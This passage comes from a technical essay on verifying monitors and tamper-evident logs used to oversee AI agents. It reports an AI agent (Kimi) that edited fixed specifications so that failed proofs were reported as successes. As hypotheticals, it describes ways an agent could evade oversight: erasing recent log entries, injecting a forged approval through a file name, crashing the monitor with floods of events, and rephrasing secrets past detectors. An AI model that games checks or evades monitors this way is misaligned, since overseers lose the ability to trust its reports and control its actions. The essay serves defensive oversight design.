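For the four-entry log, suppose the forger sends a false third entry *e*′ with hashes *d*′ and *p*′. Let *c*′ and *q*′ be the values the auditor computes from them. Since the check succeeded, *H*(1 ‖ *p*′ ‖ *q*′) = *H*(1 ‖ *p* ‖ *q*). If the two inputs differ, they are a collision. If they are the same, then *q*′ = *q*, so *H*(1 ‖ *c*′ ‖ *d*′) = *H*(1 ‖ *c* ‖ *d*). Either these inputs differ and are a collision, or *c*′ = *c*. If *c*′ = *c*, then *H*(0 ‖ *e*′) = *H*(0 ‖ *e*<sub>3</sub>), which is also a collision because the entries differ. A larger tree only adds more steps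 of the same kind.

Consistency proofs give a similar guarantee, which Crosby and Wallach call historical consistency. If a valid consistency proof connects two roots, and valid inclusion proofs show an entry at the same position under each root, the two entries must be identical.

Collisions must exist because a hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so the theorem can assume only that nobody can find one. That assumption can become false. Cox notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable hash function in 1995, but that in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to produce collisions. An operator who keeps logs for many years may have to rehash them with a newer function before the old one fails.

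*Auditable data structures* (Canciani, Felicioli and colleagues, 2023) sets a lower minimum for the hash of a data structure, requiring only that it be hard to find a second input with the same hash as a given one. This may be too weak for agent logs, because agents write some of the text in their own entries. An agent that could find collisions might prepare two texts with the same hash, log one and later swap in the other.

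*Error Credits* (2024) proves that a program for checking inclusion proofs has only a small probability of giving a wrong answer, at most a fixed amount per hash multiplied by the height of the tree. For a sense of scale, if SHA-256 behaved like a random function, the chance of any collision among 2<sup>60</sup> hashes would be below 2<sup>−137</sup>.

The theorem also assumes that the auditor has the right root. If the only copy of the root is on the operator's server, an intruder can delete the entry about f2, rebuild the tree and replace the root. Every check will then pass, because the new root is correct for the new log. Somebody outside the operator's control must therefore hold earlier roots. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and require the programs that submit events to pass each new root to auditors immediately.

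### Four properties of a log

People who call a log "complete" or "trustworthy" may have any of four properties in mind. The send of f2 shows how they differ:

- **Entries are unchanged.** Nobody has edited the third entry so that it names f1. The theorem establishes this for every entry covered by a root that an outsider holds.
- **No entry was removed.** The send of f2 is still in the log. The theorem establishes this too, as long as the auditor demands consistency proofs.
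- **Every event was entered.** If the logging program never received the send of f2, it built a perfectly valid tree from the other three events. The theorem doesn't cover this.
- **Each entry is true.** If bot sent f2 but reported f1, the tree preserves the false report. The theorem doesn't cover this either, and Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program could submit garbage.

Signed receipts help with part of the third property, but only for events that somebody submitted to the log. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. When somebody submits a certificate, the log operator returns a receipt, which is a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, reports Chase and Meiklejohn's result that these promises can be used as evidence against an operator who breaks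 them, and that nobody can frame an honest operator.

An auditor may also want to know that a search of the log has returned every matching entry. Crosby and Wallach's method stores a flag with each hash in the tree and sets it if any entry below is flagged. Suppose the operator flags violations, which are *e*<sub>3</sub> and *e*<sub>4</sub> in the example. It answers a search for them by sending those two entries and the unflagged hash *p*. The flags are part of what the operator hashes, so the auditor can recompute the root and confirm that the skipped half contains no flagged entry. The same method lets an operator delete old entries by agreement and prove that none of the deleted entries was flagged. Both proofs depend on the operator having set the right flags when it added the entries.

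### Two agent systems from 2026

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a monitor that reads from an append-only, tamper-evident store of agent actions. They write that this architecture ensures the monitor "has a complete, trustworthy record of agent behavior", but it doesn't. An append-only store can provide the first two properties, but a complete record needs the third and a trustworthy one needs the fourth. For example, one of their rules requires an agent to report any transaction above $10,000. If the store never receives a record of the transaction, the monitor can't detect that the agent failed to report it.

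*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of every action that AI agents take on their hardware. It presents PunkGo, a program that records these actions in a Merkle tree. PunkGo takes about 1.3 milliseconds or less for a typical action, and an inclusion proof in a log of 10,000 entries is 448 bytes long.

One of the five properties Zhang argues for, Completeness, covers only actions that are within the agent's permissions and its "energy" budget. PunkGo doesn't log any others. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them forbidden, and the log correctly contained 15. An overseer would probably want to know about the other five, since an agent that has tried hundreds of times to change system files looks the same in this log as one that has never tried.

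Zhang defends leaving rejected actions out of the log by arguing that every attempt uses energy, so an agent can't keep testing its limits for long. However, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before it reserves any energy, and Zhang also states that a rejection changes nothing in the system's state. It is therefore unclear what energy a rejected attempt uses. Zhang mentions that an operator could choose to log rejections, which seems the better default for oversight.

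PunkGo also doesn't carry out the actions it records. An agent runs a command elsewhere, then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the submission's format, but not whether the hashes match the real input and output. Zhang states that the log records what agents claim to have done. An agent that runs a command and submits nothing leaves no entry, and making sure that every action reaches the log is a separate problem.

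For the first two properties, PunkGo protects only against attackers without administrator rights. Someone with full control of the machine could stop PunkGo, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. In another test, Zhang bypassed PunkGo, altered the third of five entries and found that its inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. The change was detectable because the original root was still available for comparison. The paper offers proof sketches and leaves machine-checked proofs for future work, although it describes PunkGo as a "verified kernel".

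### Split views and witnesses

An operator can also keep two logs and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. For example, the company's security team might receive roots from a log that records the sending of f2, while a regulator receives roots from a log that omits it. Both logs pass every inclusion and consistency check, because each reader compares new roots only with earlier roots from the same log.

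Cox points out that the operator then has to maintain both versions forever, since each reader will insist that later logs extend what they have already seen. The readers can detect the deception by comparing roots. Roots for logs of the same size should be equal. If the sizes differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce without a collision. The operator signed both roots, so its only remaining excuse is that somebody else had taken control of the log.

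Readers who have no contact with each other can rely on witnesses, independent parties who collect roots, check that each one extends the last, and add their own signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses, and readers accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Any two groups of three share a member, so a split view requires at least one witness to sign two conflicting roots.

Readers can also exchange roots through a gossip protocol, which the Certificate Transparency documentation suggests, according to *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015). In Crosby and Wallach's design, each root only needs to reach one honest auditor who uses it to demand a consistency proof. The log of an agent on a single personal computer may have no second reader, so Zhang suggests publishing roots to an outside service. PunkGo can export signed roots for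 this purpose but doesn't yet compare them with anyone else's.

Witnesses don't need to read the log. Canciani and colleagues propose that the operator write each root and consistency proof to trusted storage, where an outside auditor can check the whole history from hashes alone. An AI company could therefore use a regulator, or even a competitor, as a witness without revealing what its agents did. Such a witness could confirm that nobody had rewritten the log, but not that the log was accurate.

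### The newest entries

Outside parties can detect changes only to entries covered by the latest root they hold. If an auditor has received no root since *R*<sub>2</sub>, the operator can delete *e*<sub>3</sub> and *e*<sub>4</sub> and present *R*<sub>2</sub> as the current root, or replace the two entries with two others. The consistency check will succeed in either case. If witnesses collect a root once an hour, an agent that takes over the log server can erase up to an hour of its own actions from the log.

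Publishing roots more often shortens this period. Including the time in each root, as Certificate Transparency does, also helps. The operator can then sign a new root at regular intervals even when there are no new entries, so a reader who receives an old root has reason to suspect that something is missing.

A crash can erase recent log entries even without an attacker. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the basis of the company's Azure Confidential Ledger, stores copies of a log on several servers. One server, the leader, adds new entries and sends them to the others. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that the leader replies to the submitter before the other servers have copied the entry. The entry is then "pending", and if the leader fails then, the entry can become "invalid" and drop out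 of the log. The designers chose this order because the protected memory on early hardware was too small to hold many unsent replies.

An entry is "committed" once a majority of the servers have copied both the entry and a later signed Merkle root. Oversight software may require a log entry before an agent can act. If the software accepts a pending entry, the agent could send a file and a crash could then erase the only record of it. Witnesses would not notice the loss, because the remaining log would still extend every root they had seen. Waiting until the entry is committed avoids this but delays each action.

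### Which logs have proofs

EverCrypt, a verified cryptographic library, includes a Merkle tree designed for logs. Its developers used F\*, a programming language with support for proofs, to show that the code handles memory safely and computes the root given by a short specification. They also proved that recomputing the root from an inclusion proof gives the same result as hashing the whole tree. For security, they wrote a function that takes two different logs with the same root and returns a collision in the hash function, and proved that it always works. Hashing takes up 95% of the running time in their benchmarks, so unverified code could not have been much faster. The proofs do not cover how people use the tree's roots.

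*Verification of a Merkle Patricia Tree Library Using F\** (2021) establishes a similar result for Plebeia, another hash-tree library. It gives a function that takes two different trees with the same root and computes either a collision in the underlying hash function or an input that produces a particular hash, which should be equally infeasible to find. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (2021) covers less. It verifies the fast method Ethereum uses to update the root of its deposit list when somebody adds an entry, but does not cover inclusion proofs.

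In *Logical Relations for Formally Verified Authenticated Data Structures*, Gregersen, Agarwal and Tassarotti (2025) verified a Rocq library that automatically generates versions of data structures with built-in proofs of their answers, so each structure does not have to be verified separately. They also showed how to combine the generated code safely with faster handwritten code.

Other work models the protocol between operators and readers. An earlier proof about Certificate Transparency represented the log as a trusted database that everyone shares. Split views are impossible in such a model, so the proof could not show that readers would detect them. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) instead models the log as an untrusted Merkle tree. This required a new version of ProVerif, a tool that analyses security protocols automatically.

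CCF has a formal model but no full proof. Howard and colleagues wanted to keep their existing 63,000 lines of C++, which change every week, and judged that a full proof would take too much time and expertise. They described the system in TLA+, a language for modelling systems with many interacting parts, and used model checking to search the model for errors. They then recorded runs of the real program and checked that the model allowed each one. These checks now run automatically as developers change the code.

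The model covers agreement between servers and what users can rely on. For example, two servers must never apply different entries at the same position, and if an entry is committed, every earlier entry must be too. The work uncovered six subtle bugs in the design and the code before they could affect users. It gives weaker assurance than EverCrypt's proofs because it compares the C++ code with the model only on recorded runs, but it covers crashes and lost messages, which a proof about a Merkle tree leaves out.

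## Whether the specification states what the overseers need

VeriMon's theorem holds for every formula the monitor accepts, including carelessly written ones. The company in the running example wants no document to leave unless a person has decided that this recipient may have it, and it wrote a formula about events called Send and Approve to express that rule. No theorem shows that the formula achieves the company's purpose, because nobody has stated the purpose in a form that a proof could use.

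### Four leaks that comply with the file rule

Suppose Mia approves f1, a press release, at 100 seconds. The agent bot copies the customer list into f1 at 300 seconds and sends the file at 400. VeriMon reports nothing, even though Mia approved different contents, because the formula compares only file names and the trace contains an approval of f1 from 300 seconds earlier.

The same approval also covers any number of sends of f1, to any address, until 700 seconds.

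The approver doesn't have to be a person either. In the formula, *h* stands for any value, and only the English explanation describes it as a human. If another agent, helper, has an account that can approve files, then Approve(helper, f1) satisfies the rule just as Approve(mia, f1) does. The company could restrict *h* to a list of staff accounts, but an agent that had obtained Mia's password could still use her account to approve its own files.

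Finally, the bot could paste the customer list into an internal wiki that outside contractors can read. The monitor may receive an event for the edit, but the formula covers only Send, so an edit can never break the rule. Whoever wrote the formula assumed that the wiki was inside the company. In *After Cheap Discovery*, an essay on why companies ship software with known flaws, Sistany (2026) warns about trust boundaries drawn in the wrong place. If the specification contains a misplaced boundary, a proof will confirm that the code respects it. Sistany's partial answer is that writing a specification forces people to state their trust boundaries earlier.

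The company can close some of these gaps by putting more into each event:

Send(*a*, *n*, *c*, *r*) → ONCE<sub>[0,600]</sub> ∃*h*. Approve(*h*, *n*, *c*, *r*)

Here *c* is a hash of the contents, *r* is the recipient and *n* is a number unique to each approval. A companion rule forbids two sends from using the same *n*, so each send would need its own approval. With these rules, the monitor reports a violation at 400 because the customer list and the press release have different hashes.

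The new rule still doesn't establish who *h* is or cover the wiki. It also adds a requirement for the code around the monitor, which must compute *c* from the bytes that leave the company rather than accept a hash from the agent.

### Specifications that almost anything satisfies

A specification can also be too weak. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose an engineer renames the Send event to Upload and forgets to change the formula. No Send events occur after that, so every trace satisfies the rule, and the monitor raises no alert no matter what the bot uploads. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true, and on a dashboard it looks the same as perfect compliance.

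A monitor can meet its specification and still be useless to overseers. If the specification requires only soundness, meaning that every reported violation is real, a program that never reports anything meets it. If it requires only completeness, meaning that every real violation is reported, a program that reports every event meets it. VeriMon's theorem avoids both problems because it covers both properties.

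A missing pair of brackets can be enough. Suppose the company wants every send logged, and also wants every external send approved:

Logged ∧ (External → Approved)

In Lean, as in most logical notation, ∧ binds more tightly than →, so without the brackets the formula means (Logged ∧ External) → Approved. Any unlogged send satisfies this, so an agent could comply by avoiding the log.

### An audit of 161 specifications

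Mistakes like these are common even in short specifications written by experts. CLEVER is a benchmark by Thakur and colleagues (2025) that tests whether AI systems can write Lean programs and prove them correct. It contains 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification written by a person. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited all 161 problems in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* and found that 80 had arguably faulty reference specifications.

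They used three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The audit of each entry had two parts:

1. The agent read the English description and wrote its own specification without seeing the reference. It then tried to prove in Lean that the two were equivalent. If it couldn't, it had to argue either that one of them contradicted the description or that both were defensible readings.
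2. The agent wrote a program to meet the reference specification and tried to prove that it did.

The researchers compiled the final list of faults by inspecting Claude's runs by hand, then sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted them all. The list has 81 entries: the 80, plus one where the fault was in a helper definition. The researchers didn't use the other two agents' runs to compile it, but between them those agents flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 entries.

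The specification in Entry 72 is for a function that returns true or false. It sets conditions that must hold when the function returns "true", but never requires it to return "true". A program that always returns "false" therefore meets the specification, and a monitor that never reports a violation could meet a specification with the same gap.

Entry 89 describes a function that encrypts text by shifting letters along the alphabet. The specification reverses the direction of the shift, so it defines decryption instead. As a result, a program that shifts the letters the wrong way can be proved to meet the specification, while one that follows the description can't.

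Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 had errors in how they expressed an idea in Lean. Twelve of these had missing brackets. Another 15 confused "P and Q" with "if P then Q", which often produced a specification that no program could meet on some inputs. The most common error in meaning, found in 21 entries, was specifying a different task from the one described in English.

The second part of the audit casts doubt on treating a finished proof as evidence that the specification is sound. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the 81 flawed entries. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 whose fault made the specification weaker, and on 21 of the other 64. Sosso and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, because they inferred the effect of each fault from its type, but the pattern makes sense. A specification that requires too little makes the proof easier, while one that requires too much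 blocks the proof and leads somebody to investigate.

Comparing two specifications can also mislead. CLEVER counts them as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. If no program can meet either, they count as equivalent whatever they contain. Claude produced two equivalence proofs that relied on this.

In another 13 entries, the reference was sound but the agents' specifications never matched it, because the English could be read in more than one way. In two of them, the reference accepted a program's output in any order, while the agents required the original order.

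The rate of one in two may not apply to oversight software. People who build a benchmark write many specifications quickly, and nobody's security depends on them, whereas a company might spend weeks on a single rule. On the other hand, most CLEVER problems describe one short function with a definite right answer, and a rule such as "No document should leave without a proper decision" is much harder to specify formally.

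### Rules that depend on a learned judge

When a rule depends on a category that nobody can define exactly, such as "harmful", a verified monitor has to rely on labels from a learned judge, and the proof doesn't show that those labels are correct.

Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions in a month, the judge recognises 90% of them, and the monitor must stop every action labelled harmful. A machine-checked proof can guarantee that the monitor stops the 18 that the judge recognised. The other 2 still go ahead because the judge didn't label them harmful. Only a better judge, or a second safeguard that doesn't rely on it, can reduce the number missed.

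The judge's errors can matter more for rules about sequences. Suppose a violation consists of three events in order, and the judge recognises each with 90% probability, independently of the others. The monitor then catches the whole sequence only about 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729).

TRAC, the method from Alamdari and colleagues, makes the effect of a wrong label easy to follow, because after each step it keeps only the part of the rule that remains to be satisfied. Suppose the rule is that the agent must at some point pick something up and later put it down. Once the labeller reports a pick-up, the remaining rule is "eventually put it down". If the agent never picked anything up, TRAC will still report the rule as satisfied at the next real put-down. In the basic version that verdict is permanent. The researchers therefore added a version that restores the original rule after each verdict,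 so that one wrong label can't determine the verdict for the rest of the run.

They also measured the labels' accuracy. In the cooking and school-science settings, five of the six language models they tested were 98% or 99% accurate. The smallest, Qwen-7B, reached 87% in cooking and 98% in science. In the truck-delivery setting, all six scored between 77% and 79%, and the larger models were no better than the smaller ones.

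The paper describes language models as highly effective labellers, but whether 99% accuracy is enough depends on how many labels a verdict needs. If errors were independent, 100 labels would all be correct only 37% of the time at 99% accuracy, and ten labels only 8% of the time at 78%. Some wrong labels don't affect the verdict, and TRAC still outscored the language-model judges on truck deliveries. But those judges were weak, so outscoring them doesn't show that TRAC is reliable enough to enforce a rule.

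Alamdari and colleagues also tried to prevent violations. Their extended monitor samples the agent's possible next steps and estimates the probability that it will break a rule within three steps. If the estimate is too high, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five alternative actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder of the rule to the agent's prompt.
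- It hands the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

Over 40 runs per method, every combination of model and setting had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. The soundness theorem doesn't extend to the predictions, though, so an agent can still break a rule in a way that none of the samples contained.

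### Putting a bound on the risk

Most classifiers produce a probability, and a monitor that turns it into "yes" or "no" discards information. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing secrets and another a 25% chance, and an agent wants to send a summary of both to an outside service. With a cut-off of 50%, neither message counts as secret and the monitor allows the action. Yet if the contents of the two messages are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one contains secrets.

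Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, keep the probabilities and use them to calculate an upper limit on the chance that an action breaks the policy. In their main example, an agent redacts a.txt, combines the result with b.txt and sends the combined file to a supplier. There is a 90% chance that a.txt is sensitive, a 20% chance that b.txt is, and a 10% chance that the redaction fails. The combined file is sensitive if b.txt is sensitive, or if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails.

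If the three facts are independent, the risk is:

- 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 that sensitive text from a.txt survives the redaction;
- 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272 that the combined file is sensitive.

But the three facts may not be independent. A redaction tool might fail on the kind of secret that a.txt contains, in which case sensitive text survives with probability 0.1. If that happens only when b.txt is harmless, the two risks never overlap and the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. This is the highest total possible, however the three facts are related. A company that blocks sends with a risk of 30% or more would block this one based on that total, but would allow it if it assumed independence.

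Finding the worst case exactly requires considering every combination of true and false facts, and each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. The researchers therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They prove that the result is never lower than the true worst case, so the approximation may block more than necessary but never less.

On two sets of recorded agent runs, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the chosen limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were above it. A simulation that assumed independence missed 8% to 40% of the actions it should have blocked. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, the researchers generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random and left out the more complicated runs, for which they couldn't compute the exact risk. The experiment therefore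 shows that the approximation is close to the exact calculation, but not how many real leaks the method would prevent.

The guarantee also depends on correct starting probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose testing each tool on labelled examples and using a statistical upper limit on its failure rate. For instance, if a redaction tool made no mistakes on 300 test documents, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the tool fails on at most about 1% of similar documents.

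An agent trying to leak something would look for a document unlike those. The researchers explicitly assume that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail, and they leave testing this assumption out of scope. I would worry about this assumption most when overseeing capable agents, because the 1% is meaningless if an agent can rephrase a secret until the detector misses it.

Long runs are also a problem because the worst-case risk can climb towards 100% as an agent combines more files, even when each file is probably harmless. The monitor then has to block nearly everything or keep asking a person for permission.

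### Proofs about the physical world and human intent

People who work on AI safety disagree about how far proofs can reach beyond software. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want proofs to cover hardware and physical devices as well as code. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a short and simple program can check it. People could therefore use software written by an AI they don't trust, as long as the software comes with a proof that it meets their requirements. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible.

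*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task of guaranteeing an AI's safety into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

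Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. The threats that worry people most involve systems too complicated to model well. For example, a proof that a new DNA sequence could never hurt anyone would need an accurate model of the human body. Even with a good model, people could rarely measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time to prevent the major threats. He adds that a proof about a physical device is of little use to someone who can't inspect the device to check that it matches the one in the proof.

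Brian Cantwell Smith had made a more general version of this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). A program works with a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification written in terms of that model, and no comparable theory covers the relation between the model and the world. But the program acts in the world, including the parts the model omits. In Smith's example, an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of a formal specification too.

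Advocates of guaranteed safety can reply that they promised only a guarantee relative to a model. The model can be inexact, as long as the range of outcomes it allows includes the real one, and it can give probabilities. Engineers already design bridges with simplified physics and a generous safety margin. They also choose designs they know how to analyse, and developers could do the same for AI systems in dangerous roles.

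This is a good reply for a bridge but a weaker one for the human body, because a model cautious enough to include everything a new DNA sequence might do would probably rule out almost every sequence. The same difficulty appears on a small scale even in the model that covered only files and a redaction tool, where the worst-case risk climbs towards 100% over a long agent run.

Much of the file rule avoids Dickson's objections because it concerns data. A program can determine exactly whether two hashes match or whether 600 seconds have passed on the system clock. The objections apply where a record stands in for something the program can't check. Approve(mia, f1) records a click, but the company cares about whether Mia read the file and understood who would receive it. If she has to approve 200 files an hour, she will keep clicking but probably stop judging each file. The objections apply to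 almost all of a rule that an agent must never cause harm.

Overseers should therefore write rules about digital events wherever possible, and test by other means whether those events still correspond to what people care about. The company could prove that every send has a matching approval, then occasionally put an unsuitable file in Mia's queue to see whether she rejects it.

### How people check a specification

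The most basic check is to have people read the specification, including people who know its purpose but didn't write it. Reading alone misses a lot, as the CLEVER faults show. It helps to give readers concrete traces and ask them for the right verdict before they see the monitor's. If asked whether bot may send f1 after replacing f1's contents, a reader would say no, and the difference from the monitor's verdict would expose the gap.

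Another check is to have a second person or an AI write a specification independently from the same English description, then try to prove it equivalent to the original. Sosso and colleagues found most of the faults in CLEVER this way. Feng and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested CLEVER's specifications on automatically generated examples and flagged 18 of the 161. But two independent writers can still make the same mistake, and in three cases an agent's specification had the same fault as the reference.

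Mutation testing introduces deliberate changes to check whether the specification is strong enough to detect them. The company could alter its monitor so that it accepts approvals up to 6,000 seconds old, or ignores every tenth send. If the altered program still meets the specification, the specification is too weak. For entry 72, a mutation that made the program always return "false" would have revealed the fault at once. The company can also mutate the rule, for example by deleting the recipient, and check that at least one of its test traces gets a different verdict.

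Vacuity tests check whether a rule holds for the wrong reason. For the file rule, the company would check that Send events occur in recent traces, that at least one possible trace breaks the rule, and that at least one trace with a send satisfies it. A daily count of Send events would have revealed the renaming to Upload within a day. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a program's specification to come with an example program that provably meets it, which rules out specifications that no program can satisfy.

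If an older system already does the job, developers can compare the new one with it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has an authorisation engine that decides, about a billion times per second, whether a request to its cloud services is allowed under the customer's access policies. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, describe how AWS spent four years replacing the engine with one written and verified in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs.

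AWS's customers relied on what the old engine actually did, so the new specification had to describe that behaviour in full. Throughout development, the team gave both engines the same requests and compared their answers, eventually covering 10<sup>15</sup> samples from real use. Since the new engine was proved to meet its specification, a difference would usually mean a mistake in the specification or in the unverified code around the engine. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one.

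The comparison establishes that the new engine agrees with the old one, including on any decision the old one got wrong, which is what AWS wanted. A company writing its first rules for AI agents has no old engine to copy, but it can run the monitor on live traces for a few weeks without acting on the verdicts and have people review a sample. The sample should include sends the monitor allowed, because a rule that is too weak lets sends through without raising an alarm.

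### Weakening a rule to meet a deadline

A good specification can also get worse later. When code doesn't meet its specification, the proof fails, and the developers can either fix the code or change the specification until the proof succeeds. Changing the specification is tempting when a release date is close. Sistany considers this harder to detect than a decision to ship with a known flaw, because it looks like engineering judgement. He offers no data on how often it happens. He recommends that companies review changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code, and that they start doing so before the first deadline.

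AI systems that write proofs can change what they were asked to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it had been told to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a fixed specification, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers then added an automatic check that restored the original text.

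With a general monitor like VeriMon, weakening a rule doesn't even cause a proof to fail. Suppose reviewers are slow and sales staff complain that the bot keeps missing the 10-minute limit. Somebody changes the limit from 600 seconds to 86,400, and an approval now lasts 24 hours. VeriMon's theorem covers the new formula just as it covered the old one, so the overseers get no warning. The company could require two people to approve any change to a formula and record each version in the tamper-evident log. An auditor who later investigates a leak could then find out which rule was in force at the time and who had relaxed it.

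## Code that the proof does not cover

If the company has written exactly the rule it needs, VeriMon's theorem guarantees the right verdicts on every trace. But other code produces the trace and delivers the verdicts, and nobody has proved that code correct. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a study of verified cryptographic libraries, uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them.

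### The boundary around the example monitor

Inside the boundary is the OCaml code that Isabelle generated from VeriMon's verified definitions. To apply the file rule, the company needs at least five other parts:

- An event parser turns raw records into events such as Send(bot, f1). If it cuts off file names after 64 characters, two files whose names start the same way become one file in the trace, and an approval of either permits both.
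- A clock supplies the time-stamps. If it stops for an hour, every recent approval stays valid for an extra hour. The theorem's condition that time-stamps never decrease doesn't exclude this, because a stopped clock meets it.
- A storage driver writes the audit log and saves the monitor's state for use after a restart. If it loses the saved approvals, the monitor will report violations for sends that Mia approved.
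- A configuration loader reads the formula from a file. If it can't find the file and loads an empty list of rules instead, the monitor has nothing to check.
- An alert channel carries each verdict to a person, or to the program that blocks sends. If the password for the paging service has expired, VeriMon still outputs the violation but nobody receives it.

The lost approvals would soon be discovered, because staff would complain about the false alarms. The other four faults suppress alarms, which looks the same as compliance.

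### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Research on distributed systems shows how such code fails in practice. In these systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to stay consistent. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a fuzzer that interfered with network traffic and file operations. They found 16 bugs:

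| Location | Bugs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code connecting the proved part to clients, network and disk) | 11 | 9 made servers crash or hang |
| Verification tools | 3 | 2 could make the tools accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | an incorrect program could pass the check |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

One bug in Verdi would be especially dangerous in a monitor. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but didn't distinguish these separators from the same characters inside a client's data. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and the server would carry out both. Suppose the company's event parser reads one event per line and has the same flaw. An agent could create a file whose name contains a line break followed by the text Approve(mia, f2). When the parser read an event with that file name, it would add an approval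 that Mia never gave to the trace, and VeriMon would correctly find that the trace contained an approval for f2.

Three other bugs concerned recovery after a crash. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. Another bug appeared when a server restarted and couldn't open the snapshot, perhaps because too many files were open. The server then answered requests as though no snapshot existed and the earlier events had never happened. Under the file rule, a monitor with this bug would raise false alarms. Under the rule that blocks new sends while an old one awaits review, it would lose its record of the unreviewed files and let the agent keep sending.

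The researchers traced one crash to a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and another tried to help it catch up, the function used up the stack, the memory available for nested calls, and crashed the helping server. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it needs. The first version of VeriMon also ran out of stack memory in one of its speed tests. An agent that can generate enough events may be able to crash the monitor and, if the company lets agents continue during an outage, keep working unmonitored. Blocking all sends during an outage removes that incentive, but it also gives a faulty agent a way to stop everyone's work.

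Standard libraries also caused bugs. Chapar used an OCaml library function to send messages between servers. If a message was too big, the send failed but the first part stayed in a buffer. The function could later join that part to another message, producing a correctly formatted message with the wrong contents. OCaml's documentation didn't mention this behaviour, so Chapar's developers could have made the mistake even after reading the documentation carefully.

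One of the two specification bugs was a missing requirement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code discards the second copy, but its specification doesn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't regard discarding duplicates as part of the property they set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

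### What the sixteen bugs show

The researchers searched for mistakes in the protocols for more than eight months and found none. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the team found many protocol-level bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. This is good evidence that verification worked where people applied it. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs. Its developers had proved that every message would fit into a network packet, whereas a wrong assumption about packet size caused two of Verdi's crashes.

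The evidence against relying on proofs alone is just as clear. People build replicated systems to keep a service available when a server fails, but most of the shim-layer bugs took servers down. Customers could therefore lose service even though the protocol was correct.

All three systems in the study were research prototypes, and a commercial team might have tested the connecting code more thoroughly. But the researchers concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in compilers and operating systems. Fonseca and colleagues also warn against generalising too far from three systems and 16 bugs.

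The bugs were concentrated in the specification, shim layer and supporting tools, which is the most useful result for a company building a monitor. These parts typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The team therefore built PK, a testing toolkit that concentrates on them and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of its tests connect directly to the shim layer, without the verified code, and check that messages arrive unaltered. Its fuzzer duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts writes to disk and produces false error messages.

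The company could test its event parser in a similar way. It would replace VeriMon with a short program that only records the events it receives, carry out a known list of actions with awkward file names, and compare the recorded events with the list.

### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

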